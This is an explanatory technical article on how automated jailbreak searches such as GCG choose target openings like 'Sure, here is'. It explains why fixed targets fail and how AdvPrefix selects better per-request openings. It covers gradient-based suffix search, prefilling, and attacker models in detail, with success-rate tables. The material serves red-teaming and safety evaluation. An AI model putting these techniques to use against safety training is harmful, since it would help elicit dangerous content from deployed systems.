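# Choosing target responses for adversarial attacks on language models

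## Language model attacks that search for a prompt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to withhold. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, mostly as role-play scenarios and trick instructions. Since 2023, researchers have also had programs that write them reliably. These programs try many variations of a prompt, measure how close each one brings the model to misbehaving, and keep the ones that help. Developers and outside testers use them to test how well a model's safety training resists jailbreaks.

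The search needs a number to measure how close the model has come to complying. This is usually the probability that the model will begin its answer with a particular phrase, typically some version of "Sure, here is". How a model produces text determines what this probability measures and what it leaves out.

### Tokens and the response distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

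The model therefore stores no probability for a whole response, but it implies one. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The chain rule of probability, on which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, builds a full account of these systems, gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt make up the response distribution. A high probability marks a text as typical, as Aboulalaâ stresses, and carries no promise that the text is correct.

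In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model to suggest a fruit for a cake. The first token is "Apples" with probability 0.4, and the response then stops with probability 0.9, so the one-word answer has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The first token is "You" with probability 0.6, and the model is then equally likely to write "You could try pears" or "You might like plums", so each of these responses has probability 0.30.

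Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Here it starts with "You" and ends on a response of probability 0.30, although "Apples" is the most likely single response. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so about 36 runs in 100 would return "Apples". The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Close to zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and at very high values every token becomes about equally likely. The greedy response is a useful summary of what a model tends to do, but it is only one response out of the distribution.

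### What safety training changes

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses rated highly by people or by a scoring model used in their place. For harmful requests, this fine-tuning shifts probability from answers towards refusals.

Safety training seems to lower the probability of a harmful answer mostly at the answer's first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models with those of their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens of the answer and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with the refusal phrases "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1%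 of the requests.

Two experiments support the same interpretation. Both used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's response and letting it continue. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the figure fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues prefilled "I apologize, but I cannot". Prefilling a safety-trained model with the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning scores only responses the model itself produces. Once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it has little chance to learn what to do after a harmful opening.

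These measurements come from small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models in the same terms, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so how well the description fits the largest models of late 2026 is partly a guess. The measurements still had an immediate implication for attack design. If refusal depends on the opening of the response, an attacker who controls the opening may get the rest without further effort.

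### The standard search problem

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this into the search problem that most later work inherited. The tester leaves the request $x$ as it is and appends some text $s$, the part the program may change. The tester also fixes a target string $y^{\star}$, the text the attack tries to make the model likely to produce. The program then looks for the $s$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the target:

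$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{\star} \mid x \oplus s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^{\star}_t \mid x \oplus s,\; y^{\star}_{<t}),$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by" and $T$ is now the length of the target. The logarithm turns a product of small numbers into a sum, which is easier to compute with, and the minus sign makes lower values mean a more likely target. Suppose the target has probability 0.0001 after the bare request. Its loss is then about 9.2. An appended text that lifts the probability to 0.01 brings the loss down to 4.6, and one that lifts it to 0.3 brings it to 1.2. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model writes after the target.

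Zou and colleagues chose as the target an opening phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, on the intuition that a model which has begun to agree will usually carry on. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, some far more natural for the model than the one the tester wrote, and because an answer to one request can't serve as the target for another. Targeting only the first token can also fail, since appended text that changes the subject and asks for a joke would make "Sure" likely too.

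A program searching for a prompt can't make tiny changes, as it can to an image's pixel values, because no token lies halfway between two others. Trying every possible swap at every position would take far too many runs of the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, first narrows down the swaps using the gradient, which measures how a small change in an input would change the loss. GCG computes the gradient for the tokens of the appended text and shortlists the swaps it predicts would help. These predictions are unreliable because replacing a token is not a small change, so GCG then runs the model on a sample from the shortlist and measures the true loss of each candidate. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process. By adding up losses over several requests and several models, the same procedure can look for one text that works on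 many.

GCG made models output the exact target string much more often than earlier methods did. It succeeded on 88% of target strings for Vicuna-7B and 57% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt, the most similar earlier method.

GCG was the starting point for a large family of attacks. Their search methods have improved a great deal in three years, but the objective has mostly stayed the same. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of GCG and adds new ones designed by AI agents, all of which search for text that minimises a target-string loss. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes how the search allocates computation and how it weighs easy requests against hard ones, but still scores each candidate by the likelihood of a preset affirmative opening. A survey passage in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic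 Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces GCG, with its preset opening, as the representative method.

### Attack text, target string and outcome

Much confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish the attack text, the target string and the outcome the tester cares about. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse to write limericks, and the tester wants it to write one. The attack text is what the program appends to the request, and it often looks like gibberish. The target string might be "Sure, here is a limerick". The model can produce that string and then decline, in which case the search has reached its objective but the tester has no limerick. The model can also write a limerick that opens with "There once was", while the loss may still be high because the response doesn't begin with the target string.

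AdvBench, the request set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. An attack on a string succeeds only if the model outputs that exact string, so the target is also the outcome being measured. The behaviours are written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow them, so the affirmative opening used as the target only stands in for the outcome. Success rates on the two halves can differ for the same model. When GCG attacked 100 items of each kind one at a time, it succeeded on 88 strings and 99 behaviours with Vicuna-7B, but on 57 strings and 56 behaviours with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

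The word "adaptive" can also cause confusion, because an adaptive attack can have a fixed target. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses the word in the sense common in computer security, for an attack built with a particular defence in mind. The attack fits its instructions to the model and, where the model's probabilities are available, also searches for a separate appended text for each request. That search always maximises the probability of the same first word, "Sure". A couple of other affirmative words gave no improvement. An adaptive target, by contrast, is one that the tester chooses or revises for each request based on the model's own responses.

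### Access, judges and request sets

GCG uses gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. Testers call access to the weights white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two more limited kinds of access. In one, the attacker can send prompts and see the probabilities of the output tokens, and in the other, the attacker sees only the finished text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and explains that studying it tests a system against the worst case. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can get weights that have been published. Attack texts found on open models sometimes also work on closed ones. When Zou and colleagues pooled several such texts, they worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests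 to Claude 2, both models from 2023.

Whether a response counts as a success is up to a judge. The earliest judges were lists of phrases: if the response contained no "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", the attack had worked. Most current tests use a second language model, which reads the request and the response and returns a score or a verdict. The attack success rate is then the share of test requests for which the judge says yes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for one behaviour $y$ (here the instruction, no longer a response) and $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

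$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response and the judge $c$ returns 1 or 0. Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes go straight into the rate.

In this definition, Mazeika and colleagues take $f(x_i)$ to be the greedy response to save computation, so the rate describes only one point of each response distribution. Their judge counts a response as a success if it is a clear attempt at what was requested, even a bad one, such as a program with bugs. The aim is to avoid mistaking a weak model's incompetence for good behaviour.

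HarmBench is also the second standard request set. It holds 510 behaviours, of which 200, the "standard" ones, are self-contained text requests like those in AdvBench. The rest involve copyrighted text, images or supporting documents. HarmBench aims to exclude requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, and to include a good share that ask for more than a search engine provides. In a small check, one author given ten minutes with Google found answers to half of 20 AdvBench requests and to none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with supporting documents. Success rates on the two sets are therefore hard to compare.

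### Why defenders attack their own models

Developers want to find a model's weaknesses before release, but people searching by hand cannot cover the range of inputs it may face. Automated search covers more of that range and gives results that others can repeat. However, Nasr and colleagues note that skilled humans still routinely beat the automated attacks, which are slow and need much tuning.

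A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that this particular search did not find one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on AdvBench requests and got a success rate of 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, which has about forty times as many. They take this as a sign that larger models are more robust. But they suggest that the cause is that larger models are harder to optimise against, and they kept their searches short to save computation. The 4.0% could therefore reflect either a robust model or a search that stopped too early.

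Testing a defence only against weak attacks can be badly misleading. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had used fixed lists of old jailbreaks or generic attacks with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

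An attack can be weak because its compute budget is too small, its search algorithm is poor, or its target response is badly chosen. More computing power does not fix a bad target. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that if a better score on the objective does not bring the desired outcome closer, even a perfect optimiser may fail to find a successful attack, and the tester may then grossly overestimate how robust the model is.

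## Why one fixed opening is a weak target

The usual target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. This choice assumes that a model that starts this way will go on to carry out the request, and that a model that carries out the request will start this way. If the first assumption is wrong, the search can produce the target opening without getting the model to carry out the request. If the second is wrong, the search optimizes for a phrase the model rarely uses and may discard prompts that already work.

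### The ideal objective and its substitute

A tester with unlimited computing power would ignore openings and add up the probability of every response that counts. Write $Y_x$ for the set of responses that carry out request $x$. The ideal objective, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, set it out, is to find the appended text $s$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(s) = -\log \sum_{y \in Y_x} p(y \mid x \oplus s).$$

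Nobody can compute this sum, so testers need a substitute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens, and a useful answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

The fixed-opening loss is also a sum, although its formula hides this. The probability of an opening equals the total probability of all the responses that begin with it, whatever comes next. Both objectives therefore add up the probability of a set of responses, but they use different sets. Let $A$ be the event that a response begins with the opening and $H$ the event that it carries out the request. For any one prompt,

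$$P(H) = P(A)\,P(H \mid A) + P(\bar{A})\,P(H \mid \bar{A}),$$

where $\bar{A}$ means that the response begins some other way. The ideal objective raises $P(H)$. The fixed-opening objective raises $P(A)$ and ignores everything else on the right-hand side. The two would agree exactly if every response with the opening counted as a success and no other response did.

The target is misspecified when $P(H \mid A)$, the share of responses with the opening that go on to carry out the request, is small. The search can then drive its loss almost to zero while the model still rarely carries out the request. The target is also overconstrained because the loss ignores the last term, the successful responses that begin differently. The search must therefore make the model produce one particular phrase when many others would have worked.

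In an example with invented numbers, a tester wants a limerick from a model trained to refuse limericks, and runs one search for opening A and another for opening B. The first search finds a prompt that makes the model begin with A 60% of the time, but only 5% of those responses contain a limerick, so opening A yields a limerick in 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% of all responses. The second search raises the probability of B to only 30%, but 70% of the responses that begin with B contain a limerick, which gives 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%. A has the lower loss (0.51, against 1.20 for B) even though B produces more limericks. Even if more searching raised the probability of A to 100%, it would yield a limerick only 5% of the time, a rate that B reaches with a probability of just over 7%.

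The example holds the 5% and the 70% constant. In a real search they change, because the appended text affects the whole response, not just its first words. But a search that scores only the opening doesn't select for changes in the right direction.

Overconstraint can mislead the search just as badly. Suppose a prompt gets the model to write a limerick nine times out of ten, nearly always starting with "There once was", but produces the target opening only once in a thousand. Its ideal loss is 0.1, which is close to perfect, but its fixed-opening loss is 6.9. A search would discard it in favor of a prompt that never produces a limerick but produces the target opening once in a hundred, for a fixed-opening loss of 4.6.

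### Four ways responses vary

The more responses vary, the more misleading a fixed opening is as a target. Responses vary between models, requests, samples for a single prompt, and stages of the search.

Models differ in how they usually phrase and format their answers. Llama-3, an open model from Meta, typically starts an answer with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", according to Zhu and colleagues. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steered several models towards an answer in numbered steps. Llama-3 and Google's Gemma put a blank line before the first step and set its label in bold. Llama-2 used a single line break and no bold, and the Chinese model Yi-1.5 used a blank line and no bold. The loss is sensitive to these small differences. If a model gives a plain "Step" only 2% probability because it usually puts the word in bold, that token alone adds 3.9 to the loss.

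The natural way to begin an answer depends on the request. A model asked for a complaint to a landlord may well begin with "Dear", and one asked for a poem with the poem's first line. Requests also vary in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues note that newer models tend to be lenient about misinformation and strict about self-harm, so the same opening may be easy to elicit for one request and almost impossible for another. This variation causes a further problem when a search looks for a single text that works on many requests. Xiao and colleagues point out that an image classifier's loss on an example nearly vanishes once the attack on it succeeds, whereas a target-string loss can stay well above zero after the model has already complied. When the loss is averaged over many requests, the search keeps spending effort on easy requests that already work instead of concentrating on the hard ones.

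One prompt also produces different responses on different runs, and the loss measures only how likely they are to begin with the target opening. Two prompts that each produce the opening 60% of the time have the same loss, even if one leads to a limerick in half of those cases and the other never does. Geisler and colleagues report a case in which GCG found a text that gave the target opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. That is about as good a result as the objective allows, but the model finished the response harmlessly, in a tone they describe as almost mocking.

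Finally, the response distribution changes during the search, since every swapped token changes the prompt. The successful response that was easiest to reach at the start may not be the easiest a hundred steps later, but a fixed target stays the same. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, argue that a safety-trained model usually gives a preset opening a very low probability to begin with. If a search raised that probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-14}$, to use invented numbers, the target would be a million times more likely, but the model would still almost never produce it.

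A search can therefore fail in two ways. It can get the model to produce the opening without the attack succeeding, as happened on Gemma 1.1, or it can never get the model close to producing the opening. How often each failure happens depends heavily on the model.

### What 800 failed and successful attacks looked like

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard opening on 50 AdvBench requests chosen for being clearly harmful, and labelled 800 of the resulting responses by hand. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models with seven to nine billion parameters. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic.

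By this standard, roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models. Some failures were direct refusals. Others were incomplete because the model produced the opening and then stopped, or added a disclaimer and declined. The rest were unfaithful because the model wrote at length about something else. In one case, a model answered a dangerous request with joke gardening advice, and in another, it answered as if the question were about a video game.

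Zhu and colleagues also built a judge model to apply the same standard. Its verdicts, averaged over four GCG runs for each request, give the breakdown for each model:

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

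The success rates are nearly the same, so a tester who looked only at the first column would conclude that the four models are about equally robust and perhaps that they resist in the same way. They don't. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, which suggests that the search had failed to make the opening likely enough. Gemma-2 hardly ever refused. It usually said what the search wanted and then wandered off, so on this model the objective was at fault much more than the search. (Several standard judges would have hidden part of this, because they counted many of the incomplete and unfaithful responses as successes.)

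If that interpretation is right, a stronger search should help on Llama-2 and do little on Gemma-2. Zhu and colleagues doubled the length of the appended text, which gives the search more text to optimize and lowers the final loss. The success rate doubled on Llama-2, from 13.0% to 26.1%, but rose only from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama-3. It did not change on Llama-3.1 and fell from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2.

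They also let the search write the entire prompt, including the request, instead of only adding to it. Direct refusals then almost disappeared from three of the models and fell to 16.2% on Llama-3. Success rose to 42.1% on Llama-2 and 47.0% on Llama-3.1, but reached only 14.1% on Llama-3 and dropped to 7.4% on Gemma-2, where 81.9% of the responses were now unfaithful. The setup may explain part of that, since a prompt written from scratch can stray from the request. Still, success barely moved on two of the four models even though the search had got past the refusals.

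The hand-labelled responses show the same thing when sorted by final loss. Attacks that ended with a lower loss met fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers. The failure rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses.

Earlier researchers also noticed that a low loss doesn't guarantee success, but they explained it differently. The loss is summed over the target's tokens, so a low total can hide one unlikely token at the start. Suppose the first token has probability 0.2 and each later token is almost certain once the first is in place. The total loss is only about 1.6, but if "I" has probability 0.7 as the first token, greedy decoding will choose it and begin a refusal. This does happen, but it can't explain the incomplete answers, in which the model had already produced the opening.

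Prefilling tests this more directly because it removes the search algorithm. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the standard opening, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, direct refusals disappeared. But success rates were not significantly higher than with GCG attacks, because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained.

This seems to conflict with the prefilling results of Qi and colleagues, who got harmful responses more than half the time from a safety-trained model. But they prefilled the beginning of a harmful answer, while Zhu and colleagues prefilled an affirmation that repeats the request. The two studies also used different models and standards of success. The most likely explanation is that some openings make a model much more likely to go on to answer than others do, and "Sure, here is" has a fairly small effect.

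Newer models may also be less likely than older ones to continue with a harmful answer after saying the fixed opening. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models either to avoid this phrase or to recover after saying it. They offer no direct evidence, but developers have a clear motive, because every published attack of this type aims at nearly the same words. Geisler and colleagues likewise expect developers to prioritize removing the responses that the popular objective encourages. A target that the whole field shares would then become less informative with each generation of models, even if the models were no safer in general.

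### Changing "Sure" to "Here"

Zhu and colleagues tested overconstraint on Llama-3 by replacing "Sure, here is" with "Here is", leaving the rest of the target unchanged, and running GCG again. The final losses were consistently lower, as expected for a model that tends to begin with "Here". The effect on success is less clear. They report higher success rates in the main text but describe them as unchanged or slightly better in the plot's caption.

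A more natural phrase makes the target easier to reach, but "Here is" followed by the request gives the model no more of an answer to continue than "Sure, here is" did. Zhu and colleagues eventually chose openings based on both how likely they are and how well they lead to a full answer.

Yang and colleagues independently diagnosed overconstraint by asking how low the loss should be. They measured the loss of Llama-3's own answers to harmless requests over the first ten tokens and got values between 0.04 and 0.24. A target that the model would say of its own accord should have a loss roughly in this range. GCG's loss stayed well above it even after the search had found a working prompt, which means the model was complying, but not in the words the search was still trying to extract.

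They split the excess into two parts. If $y'$ is the response the model really gives when the attack works, then

$$-\log p(y^{\star} \mid x \oplus s) = -\log p(y' \mid x \oplus s) + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra cost of insisting on the target $y^{\star}$ instead. That is the first part. The second is inside the remaining term, because only the first few tokens of $y'$ decide whether the model complies, and the loss penalises deviations in all the later ones too.

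Yang and colleagues then removed each part separately. To remove the first, they stated the desired opening in the prompt, so that the model's natural answer would match the target. To remove the second, they scored only the target's first tokens. Against Llama-3, the baseline succeeded on 31.5% of requests, even though it already used "Here is" for this model. Scoring only the first tokens lowered this to 25.8%, stating the opening raised it to 51.0%, and doing both raised it to 85.2%. Against Llama-2, the corresponding figures were 50.8%, 20.7%, 81.7% and 77.8%.

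The baseline for Llama-3 had a standard deviation of 27.6 points over its three runs, so the small differences on that model are meaningless. The large differences still suggest that the mismatch between the target and the model's natural answer is the bigger problem. Shortening the target alone did not help. However, stating the opening in the prompt changes the prompt as well as the objective, and an instruction about format might by itself make a model more compliant.

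In the same experiment, forcing a phrase also made attacks transfer less well to other models. Attack texts found on Llama-3 with the baseline worked on 18.4% of requests, averaged over seven other models, while those found with both constraints removed worked on 50.3%. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that many prompts might make any of several models comply, but only a narrow subset also make Llama-3 say a particular phrase, and the prompts in that subset are tied to Llama-3.

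### Consistent objectives

Researchers attacking image classifiers ran into a version of this problem years earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences and got around every one, though almost all had survived attacks designed specifically for them. In several cases, they found that the loss was such a poor proxy for success that even a perfect optimiser could produce a failed attack. Earlier critics had mostly blamed loss functions that are hard to optimise.

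They call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. For the search problem here, where lower is better, this means that for any two appended texts $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$\mathcal{L}(s_1) < \mathcal{L}(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(H \mid x \oplus s_1) > P(H \mid x \oplus s_2).$$

The ideal objective passes this test because it is minus the logarithm of $P(H)$. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the fixed opening fails it. Prefilling comes close to carrying out the thought experiment, because the tester starts with the zero loss that an all-powerful optimiser would seek. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, most of the attacks still failed.

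The two faults also differ in consistency. Misspecification makes an objective inconsistent, which more computing power cannot fix. Overconstraint mainly hinders real optimisers, which can take only a limited number of steps and change a limited number of tokens. It would hinder a perfect optimiser much less, provided that some prompt makes the model say the phrase.

This matters when a tester tries to show that a defence works by running the attack for longer. *Snare* (2026) proposes a defence called TrapSuffix and reports that as the attack went from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, its average loss kept falling while its success rate stayed at 0%. The paper presents this as evidence that extra computation doesn't help the attacker. That may be right, and the defence may be strong, but an inconsistent objective also produces a falling loss with no successes. Running four times as many steps on the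 same loss can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The mismatch also appears in a different kind of model, though the evidence is thin. In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) attacked LLaDA, which fills in many positions of a response at once instead of writing from left to right. In one set of ten candidate prompts, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. Because the search kept discarding successful prompts like this one, they began checking the model's output at intermediate steps. The study was small and exploratory, and computing the loss of such a model involves random sampling, so some of the misranking may be noise.

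### A target string in an attacker's instructions

Some attacks use a second language model to write the prompts, read the responses and try again, without ever computing a likelihood. This attacker model's instructions often include a target string as an example of the opening to aim for. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, noticed that some attacker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had started copying this string into their prompts and concentrating on the format of the reply. They deleted the string from the instructions and repeated their experiment, using five attacker models against OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

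Success rates rose for all five attackers. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B gained the most, from 81.2% to 98.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B the least, from 96.6% to 97.3%. Three of the five had started above 95% and had little room to improve, so the other measures are more informative. The number of queries per request fell by about a third for every attacker, and the number of working prompts found per request rose by 21% to 65%.

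These results show that the drawback of naming one opening isn't limited to GCG or other gradient-based attacks. They aren't direct evidence about the likelihood objective, because the attack doesn't minimise a loss. The attacker model was free to try anything, but it tried fewer things when its instructions included an example of success. Morasso and colleagues also suggest that the string limited the attackers' creativity, although they didn't test this separately from other effects of changing the instructions.

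### Why testers still use fixed openings

Testers still use fixed openings despite these problems, partly because scoring them takes little compute. To score a candidate prompt, the tester runs the model once over a known text and gets the probabilities of all its tokens. To estimate the chance of a successful response, the tester would have to generate several responses to average out the randomness, each often hundreds of tokens long and produced one token at a time, and then run a judge on every one. GCG scores a large batch of candidates at every step, so the difference in compute is considerable. Zhu and colleagues kept to openings for this reason, even though their paper mostly criticises the standard one. They add that methods for predicting a model's later output from its current state can predict only a few tokens ahead, too few to recognise a harmful answer.

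A fixed opening also lets the search run without a judge. A search that optimizes a judge's score can exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas the probability of a given phrase is computed directly from the model.

The other advantage of a fixed opening is that it makes results easier to compare. If two papers use the same requests, judge and opening, a difference in success on one model probably comes from the search algorithm. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues raised GCG's success on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7% of HarmBench requests with a new search method and the same target. This large gain is evidence against blaming the opening for every failed attack. However, Zhu and colleagues found that failures on Llama-2 were mostly direct refusals, which a better search can fix. The HarmBench judge also accepts weaker responses than their judge does. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*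 (July 2026) adds terms based on the model's internal activations but keeps the likelihood of a set target sequence as its primary objective.

A fixed opening also distorts comparisons between models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 tend to begin their answers differently, one with "Sure" and the other with "Here", so if both are attacked with the same target opening, part of any difference in their success rates will reflect phrasing rather than safety.

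## Selecting target openings for each request in advance

A tester can give each model a target that suits its usual phrasing, but the natural opening also depends on the request, so the tester has to choose again for every request. Zhu and colleagues automated this choice in AdvPrefix, which they released in December 2024 and published at NeurIPS 2025. For each pair of model and request, AdvPrefix collects many possible openings, tests them on the model and picks one or a few as targets. GCG, or any other algorithm that minimises a target-string loss, then runs as before with the selected targets.

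The target is adaptive because it depends on how the model responds, but it stops adapting once the search begins.

### Two measurements of an opening

The chance that an attack succeeds through a given opening is the chance that the model produces the opening, $P(A)$, times the chance that it then carries out the request, $P(H \mid A)$. AdvPrefix estimates these two factors separately.

The second factor can be called the opening's follow-through. To measure it, the tester prefills the opening, randomly samples several continuations from the model, and has a judge count the successes. If the judge accepts 20 of 25 continuations, the follow-through is 0.8.

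But the follow-through that matters comes after the prompt that the search will eventually find, which doesn't exist yet. Zhu and colleagues use a simple handwritten prompt in its place. Such a prompt is often too weak to make the model produce the opening, but it doesn't have to, because the tester supplies the opening. They tried three designs of handwritten prompt on four models and 50 requests, and found that follow-through measured this way correlated with the success of the finished attacks. This justifies the shortcut on average, though it may still misrank two openings for a particular request.

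The other measurement is the opening's negative log-likelihood under the search's initial prompt. This is also a proxy, since the tester wants to know how likely the search can make the opening, and the starting value is only a hint of that.

The two criteria often conflict, mainly because of length. Every extra token adds a term to the negative log-likelihood that is never below zero, so a longer version of an opening can't be more likely than the shorter one. But the longer version usually has better follow-through, because it contains more of the answer. For the tester who wants a limerick, "Here is" has a low loss, but the model can still go on to decline. After "Here is a limerick about a baker from Leeds" and the first line, the model has little left to do but finish the poem, but a search is unlikely to make it begin with that baker and that line. In the extreme cases, an empty opening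 has a loss of zero and a follow-through equal to the model's ordinary success rate, while a complete answer has a follow-through of 1 and a very high loss.

### Weighing follow-through against likelihood

AdvPrefix combines the two measurements in a weighted sum. With $q(y)$ for the follow-through of an opening $y$, $\ell(y)$ for its starting negative log-likelihood and $w$ for the weight, the score to maximise is

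$$S(y) = w \log q(y) - \ell(y).$$

Suppose there are two candidates, with invented numbers:

| Opening | Follow-through | Negative log-likelihood | Score with $w = 20$ | Score with $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | −42.2 | −18.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 25 | −29.5 | −26.1 |

A weight of 20 picks B and a weight of 5 picks A. They tie at a weight of about 10.8.

With a weight of 1, the score would be the logarithm of $P(A)\,P(H \mid A)$, the chance that the model produces this opening and then the answer before any search. A would then score far higher than B, because B starts out about three million times less likely. A higher weight relies on the search, which can make an unlikely opening likely but does not optimize for follow-through. With a weight of 20, doubling the follow-through makes up for an opening that is about a million times less likely.

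Zhu and colleagues suggest giving follow-through more weight when the search algorithm is strong, for instance when GCG has a longer text to change. In their own experiments, they used the same weighting throughout, which they tuned on separate validation data and which heavily favours follow-through.

AdvPrefix gets its candidates from "uncensored" models, which are public models retrained to stop refusing. These models answer the request several times, while the probabilities of the model under test steer the wording towards phrases natural to that model. AdvPrefix then takes openings of various lengths from these answers, adds small variants such as "Here's" for "Here is", and removes duplicates and refusals. It applies the two measurements to the remaining candidates.

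### Aiming at several openings at once

A tester can also keep the best few openings, $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$, and ask the search to make any of them likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p\big(y^{(k)} \mid x \oplus s\big).$$

This has the same form as the ideal objective, except that the sum covers only responses that begin with one of the $K$ openings. No opening may be a prefix of another, since the sum would then count some responses twice.

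The loss takes the logarithm after adding the openings' probabilities, so it depends only on their total. Suppose a prompt gives three openings probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The loss is $-\log 0.45$, or about 0.80, whereas the loss for the first opening alone would be 1.61. A prompt that put all 0.45 on one opening would have the same loss. Adding three separate losses instead would require the model to make all three openings likely at once. That would be a tighter constraint than targeting a single opening, and the model could never fully meet it because a response has only one beginning.

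Accepting any of $K$ openings lowers the loss by at most $\log K$ compared with the best single opening, so it helps little when all the openings are unlikely. For the four openings used in the experiments, the reduction is at most about 1.4, which is small for a search that starts at a loss of 25. Being able to switch between openings during the search probably helps more. Each opening influences the gradient in proportion to its share of the total probability, so if a change to the prompt makes a different opening the most likely, the search shifts toward that one. The extra computation is modest because the model can score all the openings in a single run.

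### What better openings achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested the new targets on the same 50 AdvBench requests and four models as in their failure analysis. They ran GCG with a short appended text and with one twice as long, and reported how often the attack succeeded under their strict judge. In this table the figure for the longer text is in brackets:

| Model | Standard opening | One selected opening | Several selected openings |
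|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% (26.1%) | 24.0% (38.6%) | 26.0% (37.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% (16.4%) | 54.6% (69.7%) | 54.0% (70.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% (16.5%) | 45.0% (53.5%) | 60.0% (61.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% (9.5%) | 42.0% (51.0%) | 40.0% (53.3%) |

Using one selected opening with the short text more than quadrupled the success rate on Llama-3. Direct refusals fell from 45.6% to 23.7% and incomplete answers from 22.1% to 4.1%, so the new openings were easier to elicit and more likely to lead to a complete answer. The rate of unfaithful answers barely changed.

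Llama-2 gained the least. Its refusal rate fell only from 72.3% to 70.0%, which fits the earlier diagnosis that the search is the main obstacle on this model. The improvement came mostly from fewer unfaithful answers.

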